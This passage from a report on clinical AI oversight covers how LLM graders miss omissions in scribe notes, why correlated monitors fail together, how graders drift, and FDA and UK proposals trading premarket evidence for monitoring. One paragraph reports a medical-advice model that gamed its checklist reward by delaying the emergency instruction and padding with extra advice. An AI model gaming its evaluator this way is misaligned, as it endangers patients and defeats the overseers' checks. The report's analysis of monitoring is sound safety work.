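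In real use a grader sees one note rather than a pair, and under that condition none of the eight versions could usefully separate notes with omissions from complete ones. This is a serious weakness in a monitor for ambient scribes, because three earlier human audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in the scribes' notes. Physicians in another study that Fox and colleagues cite also caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, but they caught factual errors at about the same rate.

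Telling the graders to look for missing information helped little. Having them list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. This method would flag about 37 of them, along with 56 complete notes, so most of its flags would be wrong. Even so, a clinician who read the 93 flagged notes would find 37 omissions, compared with about nine in 93 notes chosen at random. The method is therefore useful for choosing which notes to read, but it would miss about 63 of the 100 faulty notes.

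These figures may differ in a hospital. When Fox and colleagues tried the graders on 261 notes from real commercial scribes, the thresholds they had set on their own test notes no longer worked, and they had to recalibrate them. Fox works for Composo, which runs a grader commercially and so has an interest in favorable results, but the results for ordinary graders were not favorable.

Disagreement among clinicians makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. Several clinicians should therefore rate the same text separately, without seeing the grader's score. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used graders, in which 13 studies had no check by human experts and the others typically used about three experts.

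Graders and clinicians can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that, in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), graders and clinicians who agreed that an answer was incomplete rarely identified the same omission. A developer who fixed the omission identified by the grader could therefore leave the clinically important gap in place.

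### Why several monitors can miss the same error

A hospital might try to make up for one weak monitor by adding others. In the brain-bleed example, the model misses 75 bleeds a year on the new scanner. Suppose each of three monitors catches 60% of those misses, or 45 bleeds. The benefit of using all three depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| How the monitors' errors are related | Caught by one monitor | Caught by at least one of three | Still missed |
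|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 45 | 70 | 5 |
| All three fail on the same 20 faint bleeds, with unrelated errors on the rest | 45 | 55 | 20 |
| Identical | 45 | 45 | 30 |

In the middle row, 20 bleeds go unnoticed instead of 5, even though each monitor is as accurate as before. Adding ten more monitors with the same weakness would not detect those 20 bleeds.

Researchers have measured this overlap among language models. They describe it as an effective number of independent judges:

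effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine judges was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

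Choosing models from different companies may help but does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Both papers used general tests, so the overlap in errors on clinical text could be larger or smaller. In the children's medicine study, though, graders agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels drawn from several model families did no better than the best single grader.

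A monitor can also make the same errors as the clinical model, which is worse because their agreement then looks reassuring. Suppose an ensemble's training images came from the old scanner, as the brain-bleed model's did. On images from the new scanner, all six models might mistake a faint bleed for normal tissue. Agreement would be 100%, and the radiologist would see green on a scan with a missed bleed.

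### When the monitor changes

Graders often run on foundation models that vendors can update, so a monitor can change while the clinical product stays the same. Even small changes to a grader can greatly affect its results. In a related audit of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

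Suppose an update raised the grader's false-alarm rate from 6.2% to 12% in the example with 1,000 notes. The grader would then flag about 145 notes instead of 93, even though the notes were no worse. An update that made the grader more lenient would be harder to notice, because the notes would appear to have improved.

The hospital can look for such changes by regrading a fixed set of old notes that clinicians have already labelled, but clinicians still need to check recent notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes applying statistical drift tests to the rate at which clinicians disagree with the grader.

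A monitor may also miss errors if the developer uses its scores to improve the product. Liu and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, trained a model to give medical advice by awarding it points for each item on a list. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before training, as measured by criteria that physicians had set aside for testing. A vendor that tunes its scribe to score well on the monitor may likewise produce notes with errors the monitor can't detect, so the vendor would need a separate test to find out whether the notes had improved.

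### Varied monitors, planted errors and random review

Giving monitors different information is probably the most useful way to vary them. A sixth model looking at the same scan may miss the same faint bleed, but a monitor that uses the radiologist's report, a later scan or the discharge diagnosis is less likely to. If such a monitor found half of the 20 bleeds that the other three missed, the total caught would rise from 55 to 65. For generated text, a fixed rule can check some facts, such as whether a dose is calculated correctly, without a language model.

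Hospitals can also plant errors to see whether the monitor catches them. For example, they could delete the patient's allergy from 100 old notes and count how many the monitor flags. They know the right answer for each note and can repeat the test after every update. But the vendor must not see the test notes, or it could tune the monitor to pass.

Realistic errors are also hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Planted errors also test only for faults that somebody has thought of.

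Clinicians can estimate how many errors the monitor misses by reviewing a random sample of the notes it passed. Suppose an AI scribe writes 10,000 notes and the monitor flags 300, and clinicians confirm a serious error in 150 of those. They also read a random 300 of the 9,700 notes that passed and find serious errors in six, or 2%, which suggests about 194 errors among all the notes that passed. The monitor has therefore caught 150 of about 344 errors, or 44%. Because the sample contained so few errors, the true share could plausibly be from 26% to 68%, but even this rough estimate is more informative than the 150 confirmed errors alone.

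The reviewers should not know which notes the monitor flagged. In the mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, and a "pass" from a monitor could mislead reviewers in the same way.

This combination can reduce the amount of review needed per note as use grows. A sample of 300 passed notes gives about the same precision whether the scribe writes ten thousand notes or a million. The reduction is smaller if the monitor behaves differently at each site, because every site then needs its own sample.

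### What a regulator would need before acting

FDA has not settled how to judge monitoring software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that the agency's guidance on change control plans sets no accuracy standard for language-model graders. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, FDA asks how it should evaluate software that supervises other software.

The evidence a regulator needs should depend on what it intends to do:

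| Use of the monitor's finding | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask the manufacturer for an explanation | A log of the cases and versions involved, and the monitor's usual alarm rate |
| Order a review of cases | The monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on similar cases |
| Restrict or suspend the model | Clinicians' review of random flagged and passed cases, and a check that the monitor has not changed |
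| Accept the model as safe | Regular random review of passed cases at each type of site, with enough cases to detect a serious fault |

A regulator needs strong evidence that a monitor works before treating a lack of alarms as proof of safety. If the monitor misses every omission, for example, an AI scribe can leave out allergies without triggering an alarm. The regulator can accept a weaker monitor when alarms only prompt questions, because a false alarm then does much less harm than a missed error.

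A log can show some problems without anyone having to judge the model's accuracy. If a model skipped a fifth of the scans it should have read, or a hospital was still running a version the manufacturer had withdrawn, the regulator could require a correction based on the log. It would only have to confirm that the log was complete and rule out an innocent explanation like the one for the failed jobs in Montreal.

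Before suspending a model on a grader's evidence, the regulator should know the grader's exact model version, instructions and scoring rules. It should also know how many serious errors the grader caught and missed, and how those numbers compare with limits agreed in advance. Otherwise, the manufacturer could argue that different instructions would have cleared its product, and the audit of the three scribes suggests that the manufacturer might be right.

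A manufacturer that runs the monitor, sets the alarm threshold and holds the test cases could make its own product look safe. Fang and colleagues suggest that regulators consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, with an independent regulator or certifying body overseeing it. For imaging AI, they suggest that the American College of Radiology (ACR) could provide this oversight through accreditation. ACR could then keep the test cases secret and choose which passed cases radiologists review.

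## Whether monitoring can make up for weaker evidence before release

If monitoring reliably caught faults soon after release, regulators could accept less evidence beforehand. The FDA and the UK's National Commission both raised versions of this idea in August and September 2026. A manufacturer would release a model with less certainty than usual about its safety and benefits, in return for closer monitoring in use. Patients might get a good model sooner, but a bad one could harm them until the monitoring caught it.

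### Why generative AI raises the question

The brain-bleed model takes only head CT scans and either flags each one or doesn't, so a test on 1,000 varied scans can cover most of the kinds of scans it will receive at a similar hospital. But a chatbot that advises patients can receive any message, and its later answers depend on its earlier ones. FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing of representative samples, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

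Suppose clinicians check 300 of a chatbot's answers before release and find serious errors in three, or 1%. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. Checking 3,000 answers would narrow the range to about 0.7% to 1.4%, but only for the kinds of question in the test.

The foundation model that a product is built on may also change. If the manufacturer rents the model from another company, that company may update it for all its customers at once. The accuracy figures in FDA's files would then describe a version of the product that no longer exists.

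In autumn 2026 the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had still not authorised any generative device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counts one in its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). That device, UpDoc's tool, was cleared in December 2025 and uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which may be why the department does not count it.

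### FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies must submit. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. It also points out that FDA authorised the first change control plans as early as 2020, years before Congress or any guidance formalised them. The agency might likewise try accepting monitoring in place of some premarket evidence for individual devices before it has a written policy.

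FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The levels of independence are giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. Innolitics gives some of FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although the software only gives information in both cases. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment by itself for a stroke.

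A manufacturer could not lower its product's risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer. FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

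Before release, the manufacturer would put the finished product through standard tests, for example of its clinical knowledge and its ability to recognise an emergency. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which might mean past patients' cases, actors playing patients or a full clinical study. After release, FDA is considering these checks:

- repeating the original tests to see whether the product still meets the same thresholds
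- having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- monitoring for drift and worsening performance

FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about some devices in return for such monitoring. Covington notes that the agency has not said how much testing or monitoring each level of risk would require, or how the two scales relate to the existing Classes I to III.

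Repeating the original tests, like the revalidation that Coleman and Pencina propose, would miss changes in the patients or the hospital. Clinicians reviewing real conversations could detect those changes, if they managed to grade the text consistently.

FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes, but the controls after release may need new authority. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative product can drift without one. FDA might therefore have the power to accept weaker evidence before release but not to enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it.

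### When another company changes the foundation model

A manufacturer cannot test an update it doesn't know about. FDA asks how companies should detect changes to a foundation model they do not own, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the model's owner to give 60 days' notice of a change and keep the old version available in the meantime. The manufacturer could then repeat its tests and switch only if the product passed. A small device company may struggle to get such terms from a supplier with millions of customers, and suppliers eventually retire old versions.

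Technical controls can catch an unannounced change. In 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a fixed set of tests every night would be enough. Nightly tests would probably catch a large change by the next morning but miss one that affected only a few patients. Suppose the test set has 1,000 cases, ten of them about pregnancy, and the chatbot normally gives unsafe answers to 20 cases, none about pregnancy. After an update, it gives unsafe answers to three of the ten pregnancy cases. The total rises only from 20 to 23, which could easily be chance. If 1,000 of the chatbot's 100,000 monthly conversations are about pregnancy, it could give unsafe advice in 300 of them in a month without anyone noticing.

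A manufacturer could reduce this risk by comparing answers case by case and adding more cases from groups that an error could seriously harm. It would still have to think of those groups in advance.

FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which the foundation model's owner would give the agency confidential information that device companies could cite in their applications. According to Innolitics, FDA would want the file to cover training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. FDA acknowledges that model owners have "limited incentive to disclose". Even with a complete file, manufacturers would still rely on the owner to announce updates as promised.

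### Staged authorisation in the UK

The UK Commission recommends that MHRA authorise new AI models in stages, and compares the first stage to driving with L-plates, as British learners do. According to MHRA, hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and strict safeguards. The manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation after demonstrating the model's safety and performance during this period. The Commission hopes that this will let British patients use promising models before patients in any other country.

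The announcement does not specify which hospitals could use a first-stage model, how many patients they could use it for, or what results the model would need for fuller authorisation. The government accepted the recommendation but committed only to exploring it.

The number of hospitals in the first stage matters a great deal. Suppose a product passed its tests with serious errors in 1% of outputs, but the true rate is 3%. Each hospital generates 1,000 outputs a week, and clinicians review a random 100 a week from all the hospitals combined. They raise an alert if they find seven or more serious errors in three weeks.

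| | Released to 50 hospitals | Released to 2 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in three weeks | 150,000 | 6,000 |
| Outputs reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of raising the alarm | 79% | 79% |
| Outputs with serious errors | 4,500 | 180 |

If the reviewers check the same number of outputs, they are as likely to catch the problem in two hospitals as in fifty, so a wider release only exposes more patients to it. But the first hospitals should differ. If both are large teaching hospitals, the reviewers will learn little about how the product performs in a small rural one.

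Supervision may also protect patients less than the comparison with learner drivers suggests. A driving instructor watches the same road as the learner, but a busy doctor may read only the AI's summary of a long record. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a "human in the loop" can remain responsible in name for a decision the system has in practice already made. The mammogram experiment with deliberately wrong AI suggestions supports this concern.

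Members of the public in the Health Foundation's workshops put accuracy first among their priorities. They might still accept a first-stage model if it offered something they could not otherwise get, such as an immediate answer at night. But to judge this, they would need the hospital to tell them that the model had provisional approval, not just that AI was involved in their care.

### The case for the exchange

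Innolitics argues most forcefully that monitoring can make up for weaker evidence before release, and it proposed a similar trade at a public FDA meeting in November 2024. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the company must pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring covers the version in use and its actual patients, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. On this view, FDA would get more evidence in total, and small companies would be less likely to run out of money before reaching the market. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, so it would benefit if more companies applied.

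Its points about versions and patients are sound and apply to much of the evidence on clinical AI. The COVID-19 model in Minnesota did worse in live use than on recent images from the same hospitals, and a larger test on stored images might not have revealed the drop.

Innolitics also claims that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, FDA should accept weaker evidence before release only if doing so leads to monitoring that companies would otherwise skip, or gives the agency access to results that they would otherwise keep private.

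The United States is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. According to Innolitics, Medicare patients with depression could use the product by late August 2026, and Limbic also has a study in the journal *Nature Medicine*. Its patients may otherwise wait a long time for a therapist, so delaying the product can harm them. But a wrong response to someone in a mental health crisis could be very serious, which would put the product towards the high-risk end of FDA's second scale.

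### The case against it

FDA's request drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Coalition for Health AI Urges FDA to Keep Rigorous Premarket Review* (Struck, 2026) reports that the coalition wants FDA to strengthen surveillance in addition to rigorous review before release, not as a substitute for it.

Monitoring needs a reliable starting point, which is a good reason to want strong evidence before release as well. If a company shows before release that its chatbot makes serious errors in about 1% of answers, reviewers can tell whether a later rate of 3% means it has got worse. If the company has tested only 30 answers and found no errors, the true rate could be almost 12%. If monitoring then found a steady 5%, reviewers couldn't tell whether the product had got worse since testing or had always been that bad.

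Monitoring is also a poor way to show whether a product helps patients, because that usually requires a comparison group. If FDA allows wide release before a trial, hospitals may refuse to withhold the product from some patients to run one, as they might refuse to turn off an established sepsis alert.

Provider groups are more concerned about who would do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because they believe the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. FDA has asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. If it accepted less testing from a company before release and left hospitals to find the errors, it would simply shift the burden from the company to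 the hospitals. The hospital association's earlier suggestion that good monitoring plans could speed up clearance does not mean that hospitals want to carry out those plans.

In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, a more general position that both sides could accept. AdvaMed, which represents manufacturers, had already argued after the 2024 meeting that FDA's existing tools were sufficient before and after release, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supports the two scales but wants clear criteria and worked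 examples. It warns that without them, companies may classify similar products differently.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA received hundreds of submissions, including some from patients. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that it wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Accepting weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring would not bring that oversight to general chatbots, because companies don't need FDA authorisation to sell them and so have nothing to gain by promising to monitor them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed FDA's interest in monitoring and said that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

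The Chamber also asks FDA for examples of when "shadow mode" results are reliable enough to support an application. In shadow mode, the product runs on real cases but staff can't see its output, so the manufacturer learns how it performs without exposing patients to its errors. For software that drafts radiology reports, a few months in shadow mode could supply much of what the exchange is meant to provide, though it can't show whether doctors would accept wrong drafts. Shadow mode works less well for a chatbot, because a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last answer.

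### How earlier promises of later evidence turned out

FDA's guidance on some devices already allows evidence from after release to settle remaining questions about whether they work, although Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to use it in practice.

When FDA has ordered studies as a condition of approving a device, companies have mostly carried them out, but slowly. In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office reported that about a fifth of the 313 such studies ordered since 2007 were complete, and most of the others were under way and generally making adequate progress. Studies ordered under Section 522, often after a safety concern, had a much worse record. Of the 392 ordered since 2008, 88% were inactive, though some of these were inactive because the manufacturer had stopped selling the device, so the 88% can't be treated as a rate of neglect.

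A study can also continue for years and produce little useful evidence. In 2006 FDA approved silicone breast implants from two manufacturers, on condition that each followed about 40,000 women for ten years. By 2011 Mentor, one of the two, had three-year data from only about a fifth of its participants. In 2019 FDA sent warning letters to Mentor and another manufacturer, Sientra, over failings in other required implant studies, but did not take the implants off the market.

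Accelerated approval of drugs is a closer comparison. The FDA lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must then confirm that patients do better. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of these approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

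Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. FDA had converted 29 to full approval, 10 were no longer approved, and 7 were still undecided. Trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of the 46 uses, so FDA gave full approval to at least 9 without that evidence.

Companies have rarely lost a product only because a study was late. In 2010 FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure, because nobody had confirmed its benefit in the 14 years since its approval. Patients and doctors objected, and the drug stayed on sale. Even a failed trial may not lead to quick action. In 2019 the confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, found no benefit. FDA proposed withdrawing the drug the next year, but the company contested the decision, and Makena remained approved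 until April 2023.

Follow-up studies and withdrawal should be easier for clinical AI than for drugs, because clinicians can review 300 outputs in weeks, while a cancer trial takes years, and a manufacturer can switch off software remotely. But the incentives are similar. Once a product is on sale, the company earns money whether or not it finishes the study, and doctors and patients who rely on the product will resist losing it.

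### Conditions that would protect patients

Permission should therefore end unless the company produces the evidence. For example, FDA could authorise a product for 12 months at five hospitals and let that permission lapse if the company had not submitted an agreed number of independently reviewed cases. The company would then have a reason to finish the study, and FDA would not have to win a dispute to stop the product. Device authorisations do not normally expire, so FDA might need new powers. Congress made a related change for drugs in 2022, when it allowed FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval.

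The rules should also tie wider release to results instead of time. A product may run for a year without complaints because nobody is checking it. In the example above, the company could move from two hospitals to ten after reviewers had checked 300 outputs and found fewer than seven serious errors. A product that makes serious errors in 3% of its outputs would still pass this test about one time in five, so regulators should require a larger sample before national release.

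Some products need strong evidence before release, however closely the manufacturer promises to monitor them. If a single wrong answer could kill someone before a clinician noticed, as with software that starts stroke treatment by itself, weekly reviews would come too late for that patient. Accepting weaker evidence in exchange for monitoring suits products that make only mild errors, or errors that clinicians can realistically catch and correct, such as software that drafts radiology reports for a radiologist to check against the images.

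The company should pay for the monitoring and agree who will review the cases before the first patient uses the product. Reviewers should not depend on the company for future work. The foundation model should stay fixed during the first stage, or the company should repeat its tests before accepting any update. Otherwise, the evidence from one month may not apply to the next. Each hospital should also keep a procedure for working without the product and make sure staff still know how to follow it. A hospital that comes to depend on a provisional product, as the four health systems did on their sepsis alerts, will find it very hard to switch off, even if the evidence is unfavorable.
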